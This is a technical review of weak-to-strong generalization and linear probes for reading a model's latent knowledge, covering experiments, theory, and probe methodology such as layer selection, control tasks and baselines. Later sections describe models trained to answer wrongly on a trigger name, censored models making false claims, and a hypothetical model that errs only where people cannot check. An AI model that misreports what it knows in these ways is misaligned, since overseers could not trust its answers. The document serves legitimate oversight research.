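Burns and colleagues repeated the weak-to-strong experiment with every model frozen. The supervisor was a linear classifier on a small model's activations, the student was a linear classifier on a large model's activations, and the ceiling was a second classifier on the large model's activations, trained on true labels. Results followed the same pattern across model sizes as with full fine-tuning, which gave higher accuracy. Because these runs were fast, the team used them to try out ideas. The confidence loss and bootstrapping, which passes labels up a chain of progressively larger models, both first showed promise in these runs.

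In this version, a probe trained on true labels is a fair ceiling. The student and the probe are both linear readouts of the same activations, which weak training cannot change, so the gap between them comes from the labels. But the setup excludes what the large model could do if its inner layers could change, which added 10 points in the five-way comparison.

The same design worked on images. AlexNet, an early image classifier, provided the labels for training linear probes on two stronger networks, which had been pretrained on unlabeled images with a method called DINO. The probes were trained on 40,000 images and tested on another 10,000.

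| Strong network | Supervisor | Student probe | True-label probe | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

This result addresses the worry that, in the language experiments, the pretraining text may have contained the answers in words. The DINO networks had never seen a class label, yet training on weak labels recovered a good part of the accuracy available from their activations. The second student was more accurate than the first but had a lower PGR, because there was much more accuracy to recover from its network.

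A third experiment varied the supervisor's mistakes while keeping the activations the same. Burns and colleagues took a mid-sized model's activations on SciQ, a set of science questions, and trained weak supervisors that could use only some of the numbers in each activation vector. The student could use all of them, so it could reproduce any of these supervisors exactly. It was barely more accurate than they were, and it agreed with their labels far more often than those labels were right. Burns and colleagues then made new weak labels by flipping true labels at random until the error rate was the same as before. Students trained on these were much more accurate than their labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn and largely average out.

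The supervisor's accuracy and the activations were the same in both cases, so the difference between the students came from the kind of error the supervisor made. With frozen activations, the gap between a true-label probe and the student therefore depends on the quality of supervision, including aspects that the supervisor's accuracy doesn't measure.

### A replication with open models

EleutherAI's interpretability team repeated the basic experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B as the supervisor and Llama 3 8B as the student. The team tried 25 datasets and set aside four on which the supervisor, student and ceiling were all nearly perfect. The student outperformed its supervisor on each of the remaining 21. The team measured supervisor, student and ceiling performance in AUROC, so its PGR values are not directly comparable with the accuracy-based ones from Burns and colleagues.

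Attempts to improve on this mostly failed. Having the student relabel its own training data and then training a fresh copy on the new labels did not help consistently. The confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of the 21 datasets, but the average improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

EleutherAI also trained two kinds of probe on activations from the middle of Llama, at layer 16 of 32. One was a logistic regression. The other, a nearest-neighbour classifier, judged each question by the labels of the 50 training questions with the most similar activations. The team used these probes in three ways:

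- to answer the test questions directly;
- to find the 10% of weak labels with which the probe disagreed most, and drop them before training the student;
- to relabel the student's training data.

All three did poorly compared with plain weak-to-strong training, although probes occasionally beat the student on individual datasets. Changing the layer or regularisation strength did not clearly improve the results.

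Because these probes learned from the weak supervisor's labels, their low scores don't show how a probe trained on true labels would have done. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks, but the failed interventions are weak evidence for this because they all started from the same flawed labels. Comparing students with the fine-tuned ceiling is more informative, and any student with a PGR below 1 has fallen short of that ceiling. EleutherAI also cautions that the negative results may not hold for larger models, and that even successful generalization needs checking against labels more reliable than the supervisor's.

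### What weak labels might be eliciting

Theoretical accounts of how a student can outgrow its supervisor have different implications for probes. In one account, *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025), the student's features never change. Both models are linear classifiers, and the true label depends on a single hidden direction. The supervisor learns from $n$ true labels and then labels a much larger set of examples for the student. As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy stays close to chance. Although the student could imitate the supervisor perfectly, under some conditions its accuracy rises from chance to nearly 100% as the number of weak labels increases. The student's features give more prominence to the true direction, so with enough examples it can extract the faint signal in the labels.

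Wu and Sahai also consider a strong model trained on the original $n$ true labels, which amounts to a true-label probe with little data. In certain regimes, this probe does no better than chance, only because it has too few labels. If its accuracy were used as the ceiling, a nearly perfect student would score far above it, even though both are linear readouts of the same features.

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give an account in which training does change the features. They model a reward (a score for a model's response) as a sum over $K$ tasks:

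$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k^*(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers representing a prompt and response, and the score for task $k$ depends on $x$ only through one direction, $\theta_k$. Pre-training has given the strong model a smaller, $s$-dimensional space that contains $\theta_k$, but not the direction itself. The weak supervisor is a small network that already specialises in one of the tasks. The student generates inputs concentrated in that task's space and trains on a transformed version of the supervisor's scores for them.

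Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the student's neurons for that task then turn towards the right direction. This takes about $s^{3/2}$ training steps, apart from logarithmic factors, regardless of the full dimension $d$. In their simulation, $d$ was 1,024 and $s$ was 128. A random direction in 128 dimensions typically has an alignment (cosine) of about 0.09 with the target. The neurons that started at least that well aligned, and met a condition on their signs, reached about 0.95.

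This could explain why weak supervision raised probe accuracy from 72% to 78%. Before training, few neurons respond to exactly the right direction, so a linear readout of a limited number of them may do poorly. After training, many do, and the same kind of readout works well. But on this account the student also learned something. Having the right 128-dimensional space is not enough for a model to answer correctly, although it makes the answer much easier to learn. Part of the 78% would then reflect knowledge that weak training added to the original model.

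The theory assumes that pre-training has already divided the neurons by task, and it covers only the first of the network's two layers. Its tests use synthetic data. The supervisor's errors limit how closely the theory can guarantee that the student aligns with the target direction. Awano and Suzuki count the student as stronger because it learns the new task while keeping other abilities that the specialised supervisor never had. Their theorem therefore does not explain how the students that Burns and colleagues observed became more accurate than their supervisors on the supervisors' own tasks.

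Their results on those other abilities also matter for probing, because they show how fine-tuning for one task can erase features that a probe for another task would need. In the simulation, neurons for a second, related task kept their original direction during weak-to-strong training. Under standard fine-tuning on the target task, they drifted until their alignment with the target's direction was about 0.8. The two procedures used different inputs and transformed the labels differently, so the comparison doesn't prove that weak labels change other features less than true labels do.

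### Probe accuracy during pre-training

If linear decodability reflects prior knowledge, it should develop during pre-training, and weak supervision should work better as it develops. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open models with copies saved at successive points in pre-training. They trained each checkpoint on labels from a smaller model of about 1 billion parameters. The task was to predict which of two replies people would prefer, with one dataset on helpfulness and another on harmlessness.

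The earliest checkpoints did badly, and for Pythia, weak-to-strong generalization was essentially absent from about the first 15. Weak-to-strong accuracy then rose and eventually levelled off, with fluctuations. Yao and colleagues also trained linear probes at every layer of every checkpoint on 80% of the examples and tested them on the rest. They mainly report results for the last layer, where probe accuracy followed a similar course. The table shows how much of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy each of two measures explains ($R^2$). The probe correlations cover the first 50 checkpoints.

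| Model and dataset | Probe accuracy | Evaluation loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |

Yao and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is a better predictor than evaluation loss, the usual measure of progress in pre-training. This holds for three of the four pairs, while for OLMo on helpfulness the two predict equally well. Under rank correlation, however, loss does slightly better for OLMo on harmlessness (0.47 against 0.39 in absolute value).

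These correlations need cautious interpretation because almost everything about a language model improves early in pre-training, so two measures can rise together without either depending on the other. The paper is also unclear about which parts of the student models were trained. The main text describes a linear layer on a frozen network, while the appendix describes fine-tuning the models. If the network was frozen, the student and the probe were both linear readouts of the same model, so a close relationship between them is unsurprising. If the whole network was trained, the finding is more interesting, because decodability before weak training would then predict the result of that training.

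The theoretical part of the paper does not resolve this. It models pre-training as a search for the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the true one, training on weak labels moves the student closer until the supervisor's bias and training noise stop further progress. In one simulation, the supervisor had an alignment of 0.5 with the truth. A student that started at 0.1 never overtook it, while students that started at 0.7 or higher soon did, then slowly lost alignment as training continued. The model represents prior knowledge as the student's starting weights and has no separate activations for a probe to read, so the evidence for a connection with linear decodability comes from the checkpoint experiments.

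Yao and colleagues suggest that researchers could use such measurements to estimate, before an expensive fine-tuning run, whether weak supervision is likely to succeed. This use demands less of a probe than treating its accuracy as a ceiling. A probe that always scored 10 points below the student would predict the student's accuracy perfectly, but a researcher who subtracted the student's accuracy from the probe's would conclude that nothing was left to elicit.

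## Training a probe so that it measures the model's knowledge

An experimenter who has true labels for every question, even the hard ones, still has to choose which token and layer to read, how strongly to regularise the probe, how many labels to use, and how to split the questions between training and testing. These choices affect probe accuracy but not stated accuracy, so a careless choice can create or hide a probe gap.

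### Position and layer

The natural token to read is the last one of the prompt, just before the model answers, because its activations can draw on the whole question. If the experimenter appends a candidate answer and reads the last token of that answer, the probe judges an answer instead of supplying one. The model should then also judge whether the candidate is correct.

Code that reads a model's hidden states can easily read them at the wrong token. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The code padded shorter texts on the left to make them all the same length but did not shift the stored token positions to match. It therefore read up to 512 tokens too early, and for about half of the model's attempts, the read meant for the last step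 of reasoning fell in an earlier step. The paper discloses the error, but its results still come from the misplaced reads. Printing the token at a few stored positions is a quick way to check for this error.

Subhnil and colleagues compared probes at different layers of the network. AUROC formed a broad plateau in the upper middle layers and peaked at layer 23 in both models, but the uncertainty interval at that layer overlapped those of most neighbouring layers. Usable information peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger. The best layer thus depends on the measure, and experimenters usually find it by trying many layers.

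Using the test questions to choose the probe's layer can inflate its measured accuracy by several points. Suppose a model has 32 layers and a probe at each one has a true accuracy of 70%. With 200 test questions, each measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the probes' errors were independent, the best of the 32 would score almost 77% on average. If the model's stated answers were also 70% accurate, the measured gap would be nearly 7 points, all of it due to selection. The real inflation is smaller because probes at neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. With 2,000 questions, it would be only about 2 points even if the errors were independent. The gap formula in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding* takes the maximum over layers, so it is subject to this bias unless the layer is chosen using separate questions.

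Choosing the layer inside each fold avoids the problem:

1. Divide the questions into, say, five groups (folds) and set one aside.
2. Within the other four, train a probe at every layer on some of the questions, score it on the rest and pick the best layer.
3. Retrain the probe at that layer on all four groups and classify the questions in the fifth.
4. Repeat with each group set aside in turn, and average the five accuracies.

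Each question is then classified by a probe that was chosen without using that question. The chosen layer may differ between folds, but this isn't a problem because the average across folds measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer.

### Regularisation, labels and splits

The larger of the two Qwen3 models has 4,096 activations per token at each layer, so with 1,000 labels a linear probe can usually fit even random training labels perfectly. Regularisation discourages this by adding a penalty for large weights to the average log loss:

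$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(y_i,\ \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b)\big) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the log loss on example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe memorises the training examples if $\lambda$ is too small, and may fail to detect a real but faint signal if $\lambda$ is too large. The experimenter should choose $\lambda$ in step 2, together with the layer.

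More labels tighten the lower bound that a probe gives on the model's knowledge, but the probe may become more accurate either because it more precisely locates a direction that the model already had or because it learns the subject from the labels. Training a probe on a much weaker model with the same labels helps to distinguish these explanations, because learning from the labels would improve both probes.

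Related questions belong in the same fold. Reworded versions of one question share an answer, for example, so a probe trained on one version can recognise another. Subhnil and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether a model's attempt at a mathematics problem would end in a correct answer, using at least four attempts per problem. When they split the data by attempt, 97.6% of the validation attempts shared a problem with a training attempt. AUROC was only slightly higher than with a split by problem, rising from 0.814 to 0.817 for the smaller model and from 0.809 to 0.817 for the larger. But in the smaller model, the estimated gap between the probe's miss rates for two kinds of failure grew from 3.7 to 8.5 percentage points, passing the 8-point minimum that the researchers had set in advance.

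### When the probe learns the task

A probe can do well even on unrelated questions without reading the answer from the model. Activations represent the words of a question, so a probe can learn from its training labels that statements about a certain topic are usually false in this dataset. It will then classify new statements on that topic better than chance, even if the activations do not separate true statements from false ones.

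Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, proposed control tasks to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. One of their real tasks was to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random label and kept it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

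$$\text{selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

A probe with high accuracy and low selectivity could have reached that accuracy by memorising. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes labelled parts of speech about as accurately as multi-layer probes and were more selective. Dropout, a popular form of regularisation that switches off random parts of a network during training, did little to make multi-layer probes more selective, though other forms of regularisation helped. Selectivity can also affect which layer to probe. In ELMo, an early language model, probes on the first layer labelled parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on the second, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

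*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method that trains a prompt instead of a separate classifier. The method reached 74.48% accuracy on a part-of-speech control task, 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This gap was the smallest in the comparison, making the method the least selective by this measure, but another test in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing about randomly assigned labels. A control label depends only on the word, which the activations do represent, so some of the control accuracy may come from the model.

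Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too unlike the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess the most frequent label for unfamiliar words. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. The message is longer if the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule. The paper reports that this measure does not require tuning the probe for selectivity.

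The original control does not transfer directly to a set of yes/no questions. If every question appears once and gets its own random label, nothing learned in training helps with a new question, so any probe scores about 50%. The random labels have to follow something that recurs, such as a topic or a sentence template. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases its controls on position in a chain of reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from one run of a model into another (patching) will work, which it does more often for early states than for late ones. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, so a probe can succeed by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between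 labels and states. Each control probe uses the real probe's folds and penalty. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes at the main layers, averaging 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

A probe can have high selectivity without measuring what the model knows. Suppose the longer of two answers is right 70% of the time. A probe that uses only length scores 70% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, a selectivity of 20 points. Testing on random labels can detect memorisation, but not a real regularity in the questions that has nothing to do with knowing the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, takes high selectivity as a sign that the representation really encodes the property, but that standard is too weak for a claim about knowledge.

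### Baselines for a ceiling claim

To rule out such regularities, the experimenter needs classifiers trained on the same labels and folds as the probe, but without the activations of the model under study.

| Baseline | What the classifier reads | What a clear lead for the probe rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Question text alone | The question without a candidate answer | The topic or wording of the question gives away the label |
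| Answer text alone | The candidate answer without the question | Right answers have a recognisable length or style |
| Outside text encoder | Another model's representation of the same text | Any good representation of the text would have served as well |
| Question difficulty | A difficulty rating, or how often other models answer correctly | The probe only separates easy questions from hard ones |
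| Untrained or weaker model | Activations of the same architecture with random weights, or of a less capable model | The signal comes from the architecture, or is already present in a weaker model |

A well-designed dataset can remove some of these shortcuts. If every question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, a probe that uses only the question text cannot exceed 50% accuracy. The answers can still differ in style, and classifiers that read only the answer text have matched the accuracy of probes on hidden states. Question difficulty matters most as a shortcut when the probe is trained to predict whether the model will answer correctly, because models fail more often on hard questions.

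A comparison with an outside encoder is harder to interpret, because a capable encoder may also know the answers. If probes on the encoder and on the model under study are equally accurate, that accuracy is not specific to the model, but the model might still know the answers. A small encoder makes the comparison easier to interpret. In weak-to-strong experiments, the obvious weaker model to use is the supervisor. If a probe trained with true labels on the supervisor's activations does as well as one trained on the student's, probe accuracy gives no evidence that the student knows more than its supervisor.

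None of these baselines should simply be subtracted from the ceiling, because a model can also use shallow cues in the text, and answers it gets right that way count towards its stated accuracy.

Subhnil and colleagues show how much the strength of a baseline matters. Their probe was a small transformer with at least 15 million parameters, so its results do not carry over directly to linear probes. They compared it with classifiers that predicted whether an attempt would succeed from eleven features of the written reasoning, such as sentence length and frequency of backtracking. They decided in advance that the probe had to beat these classifiers by 0.05 in AUROC.

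| Classifier | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.814 | 0.809 |
| Text features, gradient-boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Probe after removing five control variables | 0.729 | 0.722 |

The probe would have passed on both models if compared with logistic regression, but it failed against boosted trees, which can combine features nonlinearly, because it led them by only about 0.035. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the boosted trees' AUROC by about 0.04, so the activations did contain information that the trees did not get from the text features alone.

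The last row shows what remained after the researchers used regression to remove the effects of reasoning length, problem difficulty, problem source, answer length and whether the answer was a number. This removed a little more than a quarter of the probe's lead over chance (0.5). The resulting values, 0.729 and 0.722, may be too low, because a model may write more when it is failing, and removing the effect of length can then also remove part of a genuine internal signal.

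The same study tried to find the step at which an attempt became hopeless. It sampled several continuations from points along each failed attempt and looked for the step after which almost none reached the right answer. On the smaller model, a probe trained to find this step came within two steps of it in 46.3% of cases. A rule that ignored the activations and always chose a point a fixed fraction of the way through scored 46.9%, and the probe scored lower than the rule in all ten runs. Without this comparison, 46.3% could have looked like a substantial success. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one training setup. Noisy labels and the misplaced reads may have lowered the probes' accuracy.

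Two probes on the same activations can give opposite results. Subhnil and colleagues compared attempts that became hopeless partway through with failed attempts that were still recoverable at the end. On the larger model, a probe trained on final correctness scored the hopeless attempt higher in 76% of random pairs, while a probe trained partly on how often sampled continuations succeeded scored it higher in 40%. The probes differed in several ways besides their labels, so the cause is uncertain. An experimenter who reports a ceiling should therefore describe how the probe was trained as well as which activations it used.

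### One phrasing or many

A probe can beat every baseline on one wording of the questions and do worse on another. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four sets of true and false statements or answers. They changed the wording by adding typos or stray punctuation, negating sentences, inverting the word order or translating the text into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is higher the less predictable the text is to the model.

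The study used three methods to separate true statements from false ones: a linear probe, a probe with three hidden layers, and P(True), the probability that the model gives to "correct" when asked about the statement. Both probes were retrained on each reworded version of the statements, so a drop in a probe's score means that true and false statements became harder to separate in the activations, not merely that an old probe failed to transfer to new wording.

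On simple factual statements, all three methods began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 for Llama 3.1 8B and lost accuracy as perplexity rose. Haller and colleagues summarise the loss as the slope of a line through AUROC and perplexity, where a more negative slope means a faster loss:

| Model, factual statements | Linear probe | Multi-layer probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −0.64 |
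| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −0.37 |
| OLMo-2 13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

These slopes are best read as a rough ranking, not as points of AUROC. The paper calls them standardised, but an ordinary standardised slope with one predictor cannot fall below −1, and some of these reach −5.30. A flat slope is also ambiguous, because a probe that starts near chance has little performance to lose. Haller and colleagues leave Llama 3.2 1B out of their comparison of model sizes for this reason, since its AUROC on the original statements was only 0.59.

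Translation hurt probe performance more than its small effect on perplexity would predict. Negation did not affect the probes but lowered P(True). On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, scores fell at a similar rate when the researchers kept only the questions that Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is tied to familiar wording. But some of the loss may have a simpler cause, since typos can damage the word that makes a statement true and machine translation can change the statement's meaning.

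A ceiling measured on one phrasing applies only to that phrasing. If the probe reads plain textbook statements and the model answers the same questions in an unusual format, the gap between them includes the effect of the format. Using identical text for both removes this mismatch, but the gap may still vary with the wording. If the slopes for different methods share a scale, unfamiliar wording would widen the gap between the linear probe and P(True) for Llama 3.1 8B, where P(True) degrades faster, and narrow it for the 70B model, where the probe degrades faster. Researchers should measure the gap on several wordings, keep all versions of a question in one fold, and report the spread. Picking the wording with the highest probe score on the test questions would inflate the ceiling, as would picking the best layer that way.

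### Decodable and used

A probe that passes all these checks may still decode information that the model does not use, a limitation that Belinkov (2022) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Probe accuracy shows that activations correlate with labels, but not that later layers respond to the same feature.

A feature can count as latent knowledge even if the model doesn't use it, because a probe gap is supposed to reveal information that the model fails to use. But it matters whether the model could use it. If a feature separates true from false but nothing in the later layers responds to it, better oversight may have to teach the model to use the feature, not just get it to report what it already knows.

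*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the right answer is in the prompt. The prompt assigns a word, such as "apple", to KEY1 and a different word to a second key, with filler text after each. The model must then give the word assigned to KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word twelve times to mislead the model. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly in 20% of trials. In 64% of its errors, it gave a wrong word from the list of about 50 candidates.

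The researchers trained a linear probe on half of the 800 trials to identify the right word from the activations at the answer position, then tested it on the wrong-candidate errors in the other half. It identified the right word in 73.9% of these errors at the final layer, but only 8.3% at a middle layer. Guessing would be right in about 2%. The design blocks some of the shortcuts discussed above because the right word changes from trial to trial, so the probe cannot learn it as a fact about the subject.

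The 73.9% is the best of four results. With 512 tokens of filler, the final-layer probe found the right word in 39.0% of such errors. In a variant where one key received several words in turn and the model had to give the first, the probe's two results were 35.4% and 12.4%. A probe gap would also have to include the trials the model got right, but these figures cover only trials selected because the model was wrong, where its stated accuracy is zero by definition. Some of the information may also have reached the output, since in another run of the same setting, with similar accuracy, the right word's score was on average only about one unit below its strongest rival's.

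The probe result does not test whether the model causally uses the answer, although Karim and colleagues describe it as "encoded but not used". They ran two interventions, but neither changed the activations along the probe's direction. In the first, they paired prompts that differed only in their filler, one that the model handled well and one that misled it, and copied the output of single components from the good run into the bad one. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the attention output at layer 33 restored 18% of the lost margin between the right word and its rival. Copying the output of the last layer's feed-forward block worsened the margin by 20%. These results show that late components have causal effects, but not that they act on the feature the probe reads.

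The second intervention repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that the model can use the assignment when it is nearby. But the repetitions add new copies to the prompt, so the result provides little evidence about whether the model could have used the trace already in its activations.

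A direct test would shift the activations along the probe's direction for "apple" and check whether this makes the model more likely to answer "apple" than shifts of the same size in random directions. Similar tests have had mixed results. Subhnil and colleagues cite work in which steering two instruction-tuned models along a correctness probe's direction did not consistently raise accuracy. They also cite a study of the opposite case, in which vectors taken from a model's activations steered its output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three decoding methods, including a two-layer probe, had failed to find the answer. So information that a probe misses can still affect the model's output.

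## Probing when true labels exist only for easy questions

Developers need oversight most on questions for which nobody has true labels. Without those labels, an experimenter cannot train a probe on these questions or calculate any probe's accuracy, and can measure only how often a probe and a model disagree. If they give different answers to 20% of a set of yes/no questions, exactly one of them is right on each of those questions, so the probe gap lies between −20 and +20 points, but finding its value within that range requires true labels.

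To replace the missing labels, the experimenter can:

- train the probe on easy questions, which people can label correctly, and apply it to hard ones;
- train it in contexts where there is reason to trust the model's answers, and apply it where there is none;
- train it on a weak supervisor's labels for the hard questions, errors included;
- use no labels, and search the activations for a direction that behaves as truth should, for example by giving a statement and its negation opposite values.

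Researchers test these substitutes on questions for which they do have true labels, but withhold the labels from the probe until the end.

### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen and colleagues ran the main test of the first two substitutes. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of two-answer questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and followed a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In addition problems, for example, Bob accepts only the true sum with its first digit raised by one, so he rejects 37 + 15 = 52 and accepts 37 + 15 = 62.

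The researchers then trained linear probes on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob's. In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's answer nearly always match, so a probe trained there could learn to predict either. In Bob's contexts, where the two can differ, probes on middle layers mostly followed the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer whose probe achieved at least 95% of the best layer's margin over chance on held-out easy questions from Alice's contexts. This rule requires no labels for hard questions or for questions in Bob's contexts.

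They reported the share of the AUROC gap that a probe recovered:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

The formula has the same form as the PGR, but both reference points are probes on the final layer. The ceiling is a probe trained on true labels in Alice's contexts, and the floor is a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts. A share of 0 therefore means the new probe separates true from false no better than Bob's answers do. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, a share of about three quarters.

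| Probing method | Same difficulty | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 66% | 54% |
| Top principal component of contrast pairs (no labels) | 66% | 54% |

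A contrast pair is the same question written twice, once with each of its two possible answers, and the probe uses the activations at both answers. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of false examples from that of true examples and uses the result as the probe's direction. Linear discriminant analysis also adjusts for how the activations vary together. Contrast pairs helped both logistic regression and difference in means, but Mallen and colleagues advise caution about this result because fine-tuning never trained the models on text past the point where the answer begins.

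The same experiment shows how far a transferred probe falls short of one trained on true labels for the target questions. A logistic regression trained on the final layer with true labels from Bob's contexts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice, so the planted mistake had barely reduced what a linear probe could read. The logistic regression trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 68% of the gap, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.76. Most of the missing 0.10 must therefore come from that probe's training questions and layer, which means 0.76 would be too low as a ceiling.

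Some failures also do not show in the averages. Models hardly learned Bob's mistake about capital cities, so the floor (0.89) was close to the ceiling (0.93) and the share recovered by logistic regression was −93%. Mallen and colleagues average the AUROCs across datasets before calculating the ratio, which keeps such cases from dominating. When they varied the prompt templates for Mistral 7B, average recovery fell from 63% to 41%. Nearly all of the loss came from methods that do not use labels. Contrast-consistent search dropped from 67% to −1%, while plain logistic regression rose from 63% to 70%.

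Probe outputs can also be used to flag unusual examples without supplying an answer. Mallen and colleagues fitted a Gaussian distribution to the outputs of probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new example lay from it. The best detectors separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. With logistic regression probes, the AUROC was still between 0.78 and 0.85 on the three datasets where the model behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice, so part of the signal may come from the name.

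### Why planted errors are a favourable case

In these models, the experimenters know that the right answer is available because they trained the model to give it to Alice. An ordinary model that makes a mistake may not have the right answer available. The planted mistake also depends on a single word. A model can fit this training by computing the right answer every time and changing it when "Bob" appears, which leaves the right answer in the middle layers, where a probe can find it. A model that has learned its supervisors' errors has no such trigger word and may never compute the right answer.

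Mallen and colleagues describe a harder case that their experiment leaves out, in which a model's mechanism never tracks the truth but its outputs differ from the truth only on questions that people cannot check. A probe trained on easy questions could learn to read that mechanism. It would do well on every question with a label and fail on the rest. They also note that fine-tuning on one narrow task may have overwritten some of the model's natural circuitry, and that the new knowledge did not have to compete with much else for space in the activations. Ordinary models may not keep the truth so readily available in every context.

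In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) share the worry that an implanted behaviour may be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to the method under test, so they studied errors that nobody planted for research. Two Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developer trained to censor sensitive topics, often make false claims about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs. They occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently have some of the knowledge. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false material detected the false responses about as accurately as the censored model did when asked to judge its own responses. The model's self-judgement was close to the performance of an uncensored model.

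Transfer from trusted contexts therefore works beyond planted errors. But this case is fairly easy, because the topic acts as a cue much as Bob's name does, and people outside the censored setting know the right answers. Self-judgement also succeeded, so the model could express the knowledge in its output. A probe took fewer resources but was not the only way to extract it.

### From easy questions to hard ones

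Whether a probe transfers from easy questions to hard ones depends on what makes the hard ones hard. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) increased the number of steps needed to judge a statement while keeping the subject the same. Their simplest statements placed a city in a country. Others negated such a statement, joined two of them, or asked how many cities in a list belonged to a given country. A separate series used arithmetic with one, two or three operations. For simple facts, probes on Llama 3.1 8B separated true from false almost perfectly from early or middle layers onwards. For arithmetic and for counting over longer lists, probes could tell true from false only in much later layers. Adding a few steps weakened transfer considerably.

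Probes on early layers failed more seriously on negated statements. At layer 4 of 32, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was already nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But on negated statements, the AUROC was close to 0 from layer 4 to layer 10, meaning the probes ranked false statements above true ones. They had learned something like whether the city and country belong together, which matches the truth only in sentences without "not". From the middle layers onwards, the same training produced probes that handled negation well.

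For the quirky models, it worked to choose the earliest layer with nearly the best score on easy questions. Here that rule would select a layer around 4, where the probe inverts on negations. Testing the probe on a small set of negated or otherwise transformed easy questions can reveal this problem, which high accuracy on the training task cannot. People can label these questions as reliably as the originals.

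*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares transferred truth probes with classifiers that use only the wording. Probes trained on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another reached 0.97 accuracy on statements about Spanish translations, for both a 13-billion- and a 70-billion-parameter model, while the wording-only classifiers reached 0.49. This is good evidence of a shared truth direction, since the two subjects have little in common. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements reached just 0.07 on "smaller than" statements for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.55 for the 70-billion-parameter one. These two tasks look much more alike, so an experimenter cannot judge by resemblance whether a probe will transfer.

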